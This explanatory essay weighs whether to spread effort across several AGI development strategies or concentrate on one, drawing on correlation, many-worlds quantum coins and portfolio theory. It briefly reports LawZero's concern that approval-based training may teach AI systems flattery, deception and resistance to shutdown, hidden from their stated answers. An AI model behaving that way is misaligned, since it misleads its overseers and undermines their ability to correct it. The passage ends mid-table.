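# Should civilization run several unlike AI development strategies or concentrate on the best one?

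## The choice and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody knows which way of building it is safe. Each way is a strategy, which consists of a technical approach, the organization that runs it, and the rules that organization works under. Governments, funders and developers can concentrate, putting all or most effort into the strategy they judge best, or diversify, dividing effort among strategies that differ in what would make them fail.

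Suppose experts give strategy A a 60% chance of producing safe AGI and strategy B a 50% chance. Society can back A alone, or it can split its money and researchers between the two.

The simplest argument for A uses expected value, the average of all possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a safe result counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, A has an expected value of 0.6 and B has 0.5. If half the human future depended on each, the expected value would be 0.55. Shifting any share from A to B lowers the expected value, however similar A and B are, because the average of a sum does not depend on whether its parts rise and fall together.

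But AI projects may not add up like that. A single safe AGI might protect everyone, even from the projects that went wrong, or a single unsafe one might ruin everyone, including the people who backed the safe one. In either case, we need to know how often A and B succeed or fail together, as well as their individual odds of 60% and 50%. Correlation measures this. It is 0 when the two are independent, 1 when they always succeed or fail together, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. The individual odds are the same in all three columns below.

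| Result | Independent (correlation 0) | B is safe only where A is (about 0.8) | At least one is always safe (about −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Only A safe | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Only B safe | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Neither safe | 20% | 40% | 0% |

(The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example, because A is safe more often than B.)

A higher correlation moves probability from the two middle rows to the rows where both projects succeed or both fail. Whether that helps depends on whether the middle rows are good or bad outcomes. They are good in a one-success case, where a single successful project is enough to protect everyone, and bad in a one-failure case, where a single failed project is enough to harm everyone. The 60% and the 50% also presumably assume full backing. With half the researchers, A's chance of success might be 58%, or it might drop to 30%.

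Strategies often fail together because a single fault or false assumption undermines several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two labs that never communicate can still rely on the same safety test, and if the test misses a flaw, both labs release systems with that flaw. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies similar reasoning to humanity's survival. It describes four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are the ways each layer can fail. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems are built anyway, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Only one layer has to work, so survival depends on how reliable each layer is and on whether they all fail together.

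Cappelen and colleagues estimate the overall odds by asking how likely each layer is to hold if the earlier ones have failed, which is the right way to handle correlation. In the example, the chance that both strategies fail is 40% (the chance that A fails) times the chance that B fails given that A has. The chance that B fails given that A has is 50% if the two are independent and 100% if B is safe only where A is. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the challenges facing each layer are structurally independent, which is harder to accept. They say a ban is difficult because no one player can stop the race to develop AI, and a race that defeats a ban could plausibly also cut short the work on oversight.

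"Unsafe" needs a definition too. This debate is mostly about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. Someone who counts that world as a catastrophe will rate both A and B as riskier, perhaps by different amounts.

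### Three levels at which strategies can differ

Two projects can differ in technical approach, meaning the kind of system the developers build and how they train it. They can also differ in organization, meaning who runs the project, who pays for it and who can stop it, and in governing rules, meaning the laws and binding standards that apply to them. A flawed training method, a reckless chief executive and a badly drafted statute are separate hazards, and two projects with different chief executives can still share the same flawed training method.

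Sakana AI is a Japanese company working under Japanese law, but its Fugu Ultra system uses US labs' models as interchangeable infrastructure, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Sakana is therefore independent of the US labs as a company and in its legal jurisdiction, but a fault common to their models would also affect Fugu Ultra.

The mismatch can run the other way. Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup, is committed to a different technique from the leading labs. But Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that its founder, David Silver, came from Google DeepMind, as did four of the six senior people it took on in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it rents its computing from Google Cloud and runs on Nvidia chips.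 An interruption at either supplier would disrupt Ineffable along with more conventional labs. Technical variety can also exist inside one company. DeepMind makes the Gemini language models, and Silver's team there built AlphaStar, a system that learned by trial and error to beat top players of the video game StarCraft II.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) takes the contrary view that different rules do eventually produce different technology. It scores an AI system on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements, and lets each place weight the four differently. A regulated European bank might put 0.35 on trust and 0.30 on local compliance, while a Silicon Valley startup puts 0.45 on capability and 0.30 on cost. The paper derives that the best systems for two places must differ by at least some fixed multiple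 of the difference in weights. This result concerns which system suits which customer, and it depends on an assumed scoring function that the paper leaves to future work to calibrate. The bank may well choose a smaller model that is easier to audit and the startup a huge one, but both models could still come from the same training method and carry the same hidden fault. The paper itself places everything since 2017 in a single technical era, that of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

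### Who is building frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier lab is an organization developing the most capable models of its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts only "a handful" in *Leading AI companies*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third as of 17 November. All three companies are American, as are Meta and Elon Musk's AI business. Both of the latter got back into contention over the summer, though one investor cited in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) would not say they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

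China comes next, with Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai among others. How far behind they are depends on the measure and the date. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, and in September a Johns Hopkins scholar called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests with harder ones. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points below the leader on the new set, while the best model of its class had been 3 points behind on the old one.

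Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, Preferred Networks and Rakuten in Japan, and the Falcon models of the United Arab Emirates are further behind. Axios says several of these serve speakers of a national language or customers who want to keep their data away from American companies.

The field therefore looks fairly varied in its organizations and legal systems, but its technique is much more uniform. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the method behind today's most powerful systems. Developers first train a large neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, to imitate enormous quantities of human writing, a stage called pretraining. As part of the next stage, post-training, they reward it for answers that people approve of, and the adjustable values shift toward whatever earned the reward. The International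 AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements.

The labs make different engineering choices within the recipe. Epoch AI timed how long models take to begin answering as the input gets longer. The delay grew with the square of the input's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so doubling a long document roughly quadruples the wait. It grew nearly in proportion to the length for Anthropic's Claude 5 models. Researchers would have to measure whether differences like this make the models go wrong in different ways.

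Some labs may also be copying each other directly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models with them, a practice called distillation. Axios reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts copying can explain how good Moonshot's Kimi model is. Both could be right, since most of a model's ability can come from its makers' own work even if some of its behavior comes from Claude.

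LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argues that the training recipe could be a common cause of failure. Training a system to imitate people may give it human drives, and rewarding it for approval may teach it to pursue approval. The result could be as mild as flattery or as serious as deception and resistance to being shut down. If that is correct, systems built in Beijing have the fault as much as those built in San Francisco. LawZero is promoting an alternative called Scientist AI, which is rewarded in training for explaining and predicting the world and never for the effects of its answers. The mathematical argument for its safety rests on stated assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

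The other exceptions are mostly young companies around well-known researchers. Former Meta scientist Yann LeCun's AMI Labs builds "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what an action will lead to. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs also works on world models, according to *From language models to world models*, by the French data regulator CNIL. Ineffable aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of that field, has started Oak Lab to build AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

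LeCun argues for leaving the recipe because he thinks it won't work. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April he called language-based systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That claim has not held up well, since by November the OpenAI and Anthropic models could do most of the basic tasks in Artificial Analysis's trial test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Still, a strategy can be useful to a diversifier without being better than the leading one, as long as it has a decent chance of being safe in the worlds where the leading one isn't.

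The exceptions are also small. AMI Labs has raised a little over $1 billion, and Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first large round. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### Three claims inside "don't put all your eggs in one basket"

People who apply the proverb to AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

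One is that some good future should survive whatever happens. Splitting the human future equally between A and B, rather than relying on A alone, lowers the expected value from 0.60 to 0.55. If the strategies are independent, it also cuts the chance of losing everything from 40% to 20%, and the split is better if and only if half a future is worth more than 60% of a whole one. If B is safe only when A is, the split is never better, because the chance of total loss stays at 40%. The choice therefore depends partly on the ethical question of how much partial survival is worth, and partly on the factual question of whether the surviving half could keep surviving alongside the half that failed.

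Another claim is that diversification raises the chance that at least one project succeeds. This argument doesn't depend on a particular attitude to risk. With independent strategies the chance is 80%, against 60% for A alone, but it falls back to 60% if B is safe only where A is. A higher chance of at least one success is valuable only if one success protects everyone. If one failure is enough to harm everyone, what matters is the chance that both are safe, which is 30%, half the chance for A alone. The choice therefore depends on which of these situations AI development resembles, how correlated the strategies are, and how much each one suffers from getting half the effort.

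The last claim is that civilization can run A and B side by side for a while, learn which behaves better, and then move everything to the winner. Diversification is then a stage on the way to concentration, and a failure can even be useful if it happens in a trial and somebody stops the project in time. This depends on dangerous faults showing up while they are still harmless, and they may not. LawZero warns that a system's unwanted goals might not be visible in its stated answers, in which case A and B could both look fine throughout the comparison. The labs would also have to share their bad results with each other, and the one running the losing strategy would have to be willing to give it up.

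## Raising the expected outcome or guaranteeing that some futures survive

A proposal that relies on quantum mechanics is the purest expression of the wish that some good future should survive whatever happens. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many small events, such as whether a half-silvered mirror reflects a single particle of light or lets it through. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, both results happen, and the world divides into branches that can no longer affect each other. Each branch has a weight, called its branch measure, which serves the role of probability in the ordinary account. If the mirror is equally likely to reflect the particle or let it through, each result gets half the measure.

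People can use this to choose both options in a decision. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act* (2019), describes a phone app called Universe Splitter. The user types in two options, a laboratory in Switzerland sends a photon at such a mirror, and the phone displays one option. If many-worlds is true, a user who always follows the result orders pepperoni pizza in one branch and sausage in another.

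Suppose a government used the app to choose between strategies A and B. Half the future, by measure, would follow each strategy. A would get all the money and researchers in its branch, B would get all of them in the other, and a failure in one branch couldn't hurt anyone in the other. No government could hedge this completely in a single world. It is still an open question whether a guarantee that some futures survive is worth anything.

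### Letting a quantum coin decide

Evan Ward came to the idea through moral uncertainty. In *All of Evan Ward's Comments + Replies*, he imagines an agent called Amir who doesn't know which ethical system is right. If Amir acts on his best guess and it is wrong, nearly all the branches that descend from him make the same mistake. Ward's decision procedure has Amir consult a quantum random number generator, so that different branches act on different moral views and at least some do what is right.

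One reader objected that if an action has twice the expected utility of another, it makes no sense to take the better one in only two thirds of branches. Ward agreed, and said the idea was more for people who are uncertain about the expected utilities themselves. But that uncertainty is no reason for someone who wants the highest average to split between actions, because the average already includes it. If one action is worth 1 for sure and another is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the second has an expected value of 1.25, so they should take it in every branch.

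In a reply to Ward, Donald Hobson considered odds of 51% for one moral view and 49% for another. He preferred to compromise within a single world, giving the two views weights of 0.51 and 0.49. That works for dividing a budget, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to shut down a lab.

In 2022, Nuño Sempere's *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* applied the quantum coin to human extinction. A homeowner who lets quantum randomness pick the color of the house splits the timeline, but the risks in the two branches are almost perfectly correlated, so an asteroid, a pandemic or a hostile AI would arrive in both. The coin helps only if it decides something large enough that a danger in one branch might be absent from the other. Sempere's examples include whether Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, should invest in OpenAI. Shutting OpenAI down would probably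 be a big enough change too, though Sempere doubts anyone could arrange it.

Sempere also considers spreading quantum randomness everywhere, for instance by having public random-number websites and cryptocurrency contracts use quantum sources. The seed money might be less than $10 million. Enough small differences could add up, and they might protect against dangers nobody has thought of. But this is hard to reconcile with the point about house paint. A developer could easily start every AI training run from quantum random numbers, but if the training method is faulty, every branch would probably still get a faulty system.

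### A 50% risk and a 98% risk

Sempere supposes that the risk of extinction is 50%. If the whole future follows one path, there is a 50% chance that all of it survives and a 50% chance that none does. If a quantum coin creates two equal branches with independent risks, there is a 25% chance that both survive, a 50% chance that exactly one does, and a 25% chance that neither does. The chance that at least some of the future survives rises from 50% to 75%, but the expected surviving share stays at 50% (25% × 1 + 50% × ½). Sempere acknowledges that the coin doesn't make a person in either branch any safer.

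Splitting protects less when the two branches' outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the chance that at least one branch survives is 75% − 25% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 62.5%. Sempere has many splits in mind, and ten independent branches would raise the chance to 99.9%. But if there is a 30% chance that a common cause kills everyone however the coin lands, the chance that some branch survives can't exceed 70%, no matter how many flips there are.

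The calculation also assumes that the 50% does not come from quantum chance, because if it did, half the branches would survive without anyone's help. A commenter on the proposal, gavento, pointed out that chance events in a quantum world are already largely quantum events. Even a long coin toss depends on collisions with air molecules.

A quantum coin helps when the answer is already fixed but nobody knows it. In a toy example from gavento, people choose one of two numbers, each a million bits long, and commit to destroying humanity if it is the product of exactly two primes. Nobody knows yet whether either number is. If everyone uses the first number, either all branches survive or none do. If a quantum coin chooses, half the branches use each number, and gavento leans toward agreeing that this makes it more likely that some branch survives. A discussion in *My probability that humanity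 will survive AI research is at least .01* warns against confusing possible futures with future branches. A good outcome can be possible as far as anyone knows and still happen in almost no branch.

Much of the uncertainty about AI seems to concern facts that are fixed but unknown. For example, whether a training method tends to produce systems that deceive their makers is presumably a fact about the method, and the same in nearly every branch that uses it.

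One reply to Sempere gives an AI example with deliberately ridiculous numbers. Either investing in AI research carries a 98% risk of catastrophe and the opposite policy carries none, or the reverse is true, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Whichever policy we choose, there is a 50% chance that it is safe and we survive for certain, and a 50% chance that it is dangerous and we have a 2% chance of surviving, so our overall chance of survival is 51%. Choosing between the policies with an ordinary coin also gives 51%. A quantum coin puts half the measure on each policy. The half with the safe policy survives for certain and the other half has a 2% chance, so the expected share of the measure that survives is also 51%.

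The other rows of the table do change. They assume that all branches with the dangerous policy live or die together.

| | One policy everywhere | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surviving share | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that at least half the branches survive | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that at least half the branches meet catastrophe | 49% | 98% |
| Chance that every branch survives | 51% | 2% |

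The correlation between the two policies' outcomes is about −0.96, so this is close to a perfect hedge. It replaces a 49% chance of losing everything with a certainty of keeping half, but it also makes it almost certain that half the branches are lost. According to the reply, anyone who sees something good in the bare fact that humanity survives somewhere should probably see something bad in the bare fact that it perishes somewhere. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* raises a similar worry for people who mainly want to prevent extreme suffering. More variety could make the best future better, but it could also make the worst future worse.

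### How much a branch counts

Most physicists and philosophers who have written about ethics in many worlds would say that only the first row matters. Their argument starts by supposing that we ignore measure and count every branch as one. Carroll imagines a machine that only measures electron spins, with each measurement dividing the universe in two. Under that assumption, the machine would double the world's total well-being each time, and its owner would be the most moral person ever to live, although nobody's life had changed.

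Counting branches equally also gives odd advice about everyday choices. *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes a dental patient who can have an hour-long procedure today or a half-hour one in ten days, when new equipment will have arrived. Waiting is the commonsense choice. But the patient will have split into vastly more branches by then, so if each branch counts equally, the half-hours would add up to far more discomfort than the single hour today. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding considers the same kind of growth on the scale of the universe. If the number of sentient beings multiplied by 10 to the power of 100 about every second, the value of the world would seem to grow enormously with it, and Vinding rejects such radical conclusions.

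Carroll's remedy is to multiply the well-being in each branch by the branch's measure. Branching then resembles cutting a universe into thinner slices, and the total stays the same. This also weakens Ward's comparison of branching worlds to a growing market where investors benefit from diversifying, because the total measure doesn't grow.

Measure also has a more formal defense. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace (2002) builds on an idea of the physicist David Deutsch and argues that decision theory gives many-worlds most or all of what it needs from probability. As Wallace explains in Plus Magazine's *Playing games in many worlds*, one way to find out what probabilities somebody assigns is to ask which bets they would take. If a rational person in a branching world bets as though measure were probability, then measure can serve as probability in decisions. On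 that view, the quantum coin in the AI example is worth exactly as much as an ordinary coin.

These arguments start from rules about rational preference, and somebody who cares how good outcomes are distributed across branches can reject one of the rules. Carroll gives a case. Suppose an experiment will be either very good for everyone or slightly good for everyone, and suppose a person cares only about equality. In a single world that person is happy to run the experiment, because everyone gets the same result. In many worlds they may refuse, because people in one branch will do much better than people in the other. Carroll doesn't find this preference attractive but accepts that it is logically possible. (It is also a preference against the quantum coin, which creates inequality between branches.)

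Quantum immortality offers a different reason for caring only that at least one future survives. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, some supporters of many-worlds, such as Max Tegmark, believe that a person facing a quantum death machine should always expect to experience survival, since nobody experiences a branch in which they are dead. Others, including Carroll, David Papineau and Wallace, think the person is in the same position as someone in a single universe governed by chance. If Tegmark's view were right, one surviving branch might seem to be enough. But Carroll points out that most of us would object to a sudden, painless death in a single universe, because we care now about the life we would lose. We can care in the same way about the branches where we die.

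### Whether some branches survive anyway

Sempere later added a note to the proposal that begins "No longer as excited" and quotes two comments. One commenter argues that there are so many branches that a single splitting exercise is astronomically unlikely to determine whether any survive. The other, gavento, argues that when egg and sperm cells form, the exact places where chromosomes exchange segments probably depend on the jostling of single molecules. Quantum noise would then affect which people are born, and gavento expects societies to diverge substantially within hundreds of years at most.

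Hundreds of years is slow compared with AI development. But gavento also guesses that noise in the brain would produce differences that other people could notice within weeks, and would change some crucial decisions within years. Ward disagrees about decisions, guessing that people in most recent branches make the same ones. Trillions of quantum events take place in a brain all the time, but a person makes few high-level decisions, usually predictably and from little information.

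They may be right about different decisions. If a company's board is split almost evenly over a plan, molecular noise might well tip the vote differently in different branches, so a quantum coin would add little variety. If the board is nearly unanimous, the coin adds a lot of variety, but only by making half the branches do what almost everyone on the board thinks is wrong. So the coin tends to do the least harm where it is least needed. Sempere acknowledges the drawback and suggests quantum coins for looming catastrophes where the available paths look about equally good.

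A defender of the coin can also say that natural variety would rarely prevent a misaligned AI, because perhaps nearly all paths lead to one unless someone makes a big decision to avoid it. The branches that escape by luck would be very strange ones, such as those in which the first researchers to work out how to build such a system all die of aneurysms. That may be true, but some futures would then survive even without the coin, so the argument only concerns how large a share survives.

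An uneven split can lower the expected surviving share much less than a fair coin does. *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* explains that repeated quantum experiments can divide the branches in finer proportions. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of producing safe AGI and B has 50%. If B gets 1% of the measure, the expected surviving share is 59.9%, compared with 60% if every branch uses A. If A and B are independent, the chance that at least one of them works in some branch is 80%, the same as with a fair coin.

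This should make us suspicious of "at least one" as a goal, since it makes saving a hundredth of the future as good as saving half. If a tiny sliver is enough, the objection about the number of branches applies with full force, because slivers that thin probably survive anyway. If value is proportional to measure, the coin adds nothing. It is worth using only on views in between, where saving half the future is worth much more than half as much as saving all of it, but saving a tiny fraction is not nearly enough.

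In practice, the coin also works only if the people who use it follow through on a result they didn't want, as a comment on *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* notes. If A's supporters flip again whenever B comes up, no branch gets B.

Finally, many-worlds may be false, in which case a quantum coin would work no differently from an ordinary one. Sempere accepts that the proposal would then be totally useless, but he thinks many-worlds is correct and that some wasted money would be tolerable. The waste is small when the two options are about equal. If one is clearly better, people in the only world that exists would have accepted worse odds for no benefit.

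### What a guaranteed share is worth

Even if there is only one world, how value depends on the number of good futures matters wherever parts of humanity's future can't affect each other, as might be true of physically separate settlements. If value rises in proportion to the number of good futures, a guarantee that half of them go well is worth the same as a 50% chance that all do and a 50% chance that none do. If each additional good future adds less value than the one before, the guarantee is worth more than the gamble, and if each adds more, it is worth less. This question of value is separate from the dislike of risk itself in some decision theories and from Kelly betting, a rule for sizing repeated bets.

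How fast the value diminishes matters a lot. Suppose the value of a surviving share is its square root, so that a quarter of the future is worth half as much as all of it. In the 98% example, the quantum coin then has an expected value of about 0.71. A single policy would need a 71% chance of survival to match it, which is 20 percentage points more than the coin's expected surviving share of 51%.

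Guaranteeing that some of our futures survive matters much less if other good futures already exist. Suppose our future is just 1% of everything that counts, and half of the remaining 99% survives whatever we do. Under the same square-root rule, a single policy now needs only a 51.1% chance of survival to match the coin. Hobson's reply to Ward makes a similar point about an AI that values both paperclips and staples, each with diminishing returns across the whole multiverse. Using a quantum coin to choose between them would make sense if the AI were the only source of either. Since it probably isn't, it would do better to work out which is rarer elsewhere and make only that.

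The case for diminishing value is that the first surviving civilization preserves things that later ones can only repeat. A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* is worth less than the original, and a universe with some intelligent life seems to differ more from an empty one than from one with twice as much. *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* holds that duplicate utopias could still be good, though each would add less than the first. Similarly, someone whose relatives are all in danger may care a little about making sure that at least one of them lives, on top of caring how many do.

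One objection to diminishing value is that lives in the second civilization are as good from the inside as lives in the first. The people there may not know that the first exists, and it is hard to see why its existence should make their deaths matter less. Diminishing value also makes the importance of our own survival depend on places we can never reach. On this view, if we learned that civilizations were flourishing in a distant galaxy, we would have a reason to put less effort into saving ours.

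The second argument seems stronger when what matters is people's lives, and the first when what matters is things like knowledge or art, or that anyone exists at all. A person could accept both by counting lives in proportion and adding a bonus if any civilization survives. If the bonus is worth 5% of the whole future, a single policy with a survival chance of a little over 53% is as good as the quantum coin in the 98% example. A bonus of that size would justify hedging between two nearly equal strategies, but hardly between a good strategy and a clearly worse one.

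Survivors might also be able to rescue the others, which would justify a hedge even if every life counts the same. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* describes ten identical universes where a trolley is about to run over a copy of the same surgeon. One button has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten. Another uses quantum randomness and is certain to stop it in exactly one. Both save one life on average. But if there is a probability p that the surviving surgeon can travel to the other universes and revive the other nine, the second button saves 1 + 9p lives on average. In standard many-worlds, branches can't interact like this, so p is presumably close to zero. The chance of rescue may be quite high between projects in a single world, but so may the chance that one project's failure spreads to the rest.

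## What portfolio theory recommends and where it stops applying

Investors hedge without a quantum coin by owning many assets at once in a single world, where the assets can all fall together. The mathematics of how much this helps goes back to *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), which describes every possible mix of investments by its expected return and its variance. The variance is the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one, and it measures how widely the results scatter.

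Markowitz rejected the rule that investors should maximize expected return because it never favors a mixture over the best single asset, and he thought diversification was obviously sensible. Moving effort from strategy A (60% likely to be safe) to strategy B (50%) always lowered the average for the same reason. He proposed instead that investors treat expected return as good and variance as bad. They rule out any portfolio if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other, then decide how much return to give up for less variance.

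Suppose each strategy governs a share of the human future equal to its share of the effort. If A and B are independent, giving B more than 49% of the effort is a mistake, because giving it 49% has both a higher average outcome and a lower variance. Any share for B from 0% to 49% is defensible, depending on how much average outcome one would give up to reduce variance.

### Ten bets that may be worth fewer than three

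Suppose we divide our effort equally among n strategies. Each has a result with variance s², and each pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their total is the sum of the n separate variances plus a term of rs² for every ordered pair, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n²:

variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

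When r = 0, the variance is s²/n, so ten strategies have a tenth of the variance of one. When r = 1, it is s², and spreading does not reduce it. For r in between, the variance falls toward rs² as we add strategies, but never below it. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), Markowitz called this limit the "law of the average covariance".

The effective number of bets, m, is the number of independent bets whose average would have the same variance as the average of n correlated bets. If each bet has variance s² and each pair has correlation r, the average of the n bets has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent bets has variance s²/m, and setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

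| Correlation between each pair | Effective bets from 10 strategies | Effective bets from 100 strategies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten strategies to a hundred adds about half a bet. Keeping the original ten and lowering their correlation to 0.2 adds more, bringing the total to 3.57. Markowitz made the same point about stocks. Sixty railway stocks spread risk less well than a portfolio of the same size that also includes utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Sixty labs using the same training recipe would also tend to do badly at the same time.

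Investors can estimate correlations from past prices. Markowitz suggested starting with those estimates and then having experienced people adjust them. Nobody has a record of past AGI projects, so the correlation r has to come almost entirely from judgment. For ten strategies, raising the guess from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the number of effective bets from 5.3 to 2.7.

The effective number also describes only the variance, so two sets of strategies with the same effective number can have very different chances of failing completely. For example, ten strategies could each have a 50% chance of failing, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, in at least two ways. If there is a 23% chance that a shared fault ruins all ten, and otherwise each independently has a 35% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 23%. That chance falls to 1% if there is instead a 23% chance that safety turns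 out to be easy and all ten succeed, and otherwise each independently has a 65% chance of failing.

### Variance may be the wrong thing to reduce

Some people in AI safety think the comparison with finance is mistaken. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance, but lower variance doesn't help someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe unless the catastrophe also becomes less likely.

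The objection is strongest when everyone shares one fate. If safety counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, a strategy with a probability p of being safe has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance adds no information beyond p. Strategy A has a variance of 0.24. A strategy with only a 5% chance of being safe has a variance of about 0.05, because we can be fairly sure it will end in catastrophe. Markowitz's rule would allow a sufficiently cautious investor to choose it over A.

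Higher variance can even be an advantage. Suppose the world needs 500 units of progress on safety to survive AI, and the dependable plan will deliver 100. Doubling that to 200 would still not be enough. A 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guaranteed 409, even though it yields only about 5 units on average.

In the same example, spreading effort can nearly eliminate the chance of success if success requires a result far above the average. Suppose one big project is expected to yield 100 units with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 200, and its possible results follow a bell curve. It has a 2.3% chance of reaching 500. If we divide the effort among ten such projects, each a tenth of the size, the expected total is still 100, but the chance of reaching 500 falls to 1% if their correlation is 0.7 and to 0.05% if it is 0.3. If they are independent, the chance is less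 than one in a billion.

If the expected total is 600 instead, diversifying is the better choice, because ten independent projects together have a 94% chance of reaching 500, while a single project has a 69% chance. So people who think safety work is on course should prefer to spread it across projects, and those who think it is far behind should prefer to gamble on one. Two funders may disagree about diversification simply because they disagree about how well the work is going.

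The example assumes that falling one unit short is as bad as falling 400 short. If partial progress would prevent some of the harm, the dependable plan looks better. The example also assumes that a failed gamble leaves everyone where they would have been anyway, which is doubtful if the gamble means rushing out an untested system. Markowitz thought variance was a better guide to investment than to speculation. He noted that an investor who dislikes variance and considers only the average and the variance would always refuse a fair bet, while one who also cares about how lopsided the possible results are might accept some.

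### Reasons that survive the objection

Someone who cares only about the probability of catastrophe may still want several strategies. The most familiar reason is diminishing returns. Suppose there are 100 researchers and two independent strategies, A and B, and one success protects everyone. With all 100 researchers, A has a 60% chance of success. With 50 it might have 58%, and B might have 45% with the other 50. The chance of at least one success is then 77%, so splitting is clearly better. But if each strategy needs a large team, 50 researchers might give A only 30% and B only 25%. The chance of at least one success is then 47.5%, so concentrating is better.

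A researcher working alone in a field gets little done, so the first few colleagues probably bring increasing returns, and diminishing returns set in later. Safety research is small compared with AI research as a whole, and many of its branches may not have reached diminishing returns. If safety work reduces the risk only once it is complete, and completing it is very hard, the best plan may be to focus all of it on the kind of AI most likely to become AGI.

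In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) adds that someone maximizing expected value may divide money between two charities when donations to one change how much good the other can do, as when one diagnoses a disease and the other treats it. The same could hold for a lab that is good at finding flaws in AI systems and a lab that is good at fixing them. Buchak also points out that diminishing returns justify splitting a particular donation only if the two charities are already nearly equal at the margin. Otherwise the whole donation should go to the better one. A small donor may well be in this position even when a government should split its budget.

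Comparative advantage is another reason. Suppose an hour of progress on A is worth 1.2 times as much as an hour of progress on B. Anyone more than 1.2 times as productive on B as on A should still work on B. Differences of that size are common in research. Someone who has spent years on interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks, may be several times slower at anything else.

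Running several strategies also produces information. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being safe, and B is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance. B averages 50%, so A is the better choice without further evidence. If a small trial could show for certain which chance B has, we would switch to B half the time, and the overall chance of safety would rise to 75%. If the trial were right only 80% of the time, the overall chance would rise to 67%. If it were right 62.5% of the time or less, even a good result wouldn't justify switching, so the trial would be worthless. The value of running strategies side by side therefore depends heavily on how accurate the safety tests are.

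### Seeds, gamblers and repeated rounds

Some desert annuals leave part of their seed dormant in the soil each year, although a seed that sprouts in a wet year produces many more. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Suppose a sprouted seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, good and bad years are equally likely, and a dormant seed always survives.

| Share of seeds that sprout | Average growth factor per year | Growth after 10 good and 10 bad years |
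|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 0 (extinct) |
| Half | 1.50 | 9.3 times |
| A third | 1.33 | 17.8 times |
| None | 1.00 | 1 time |

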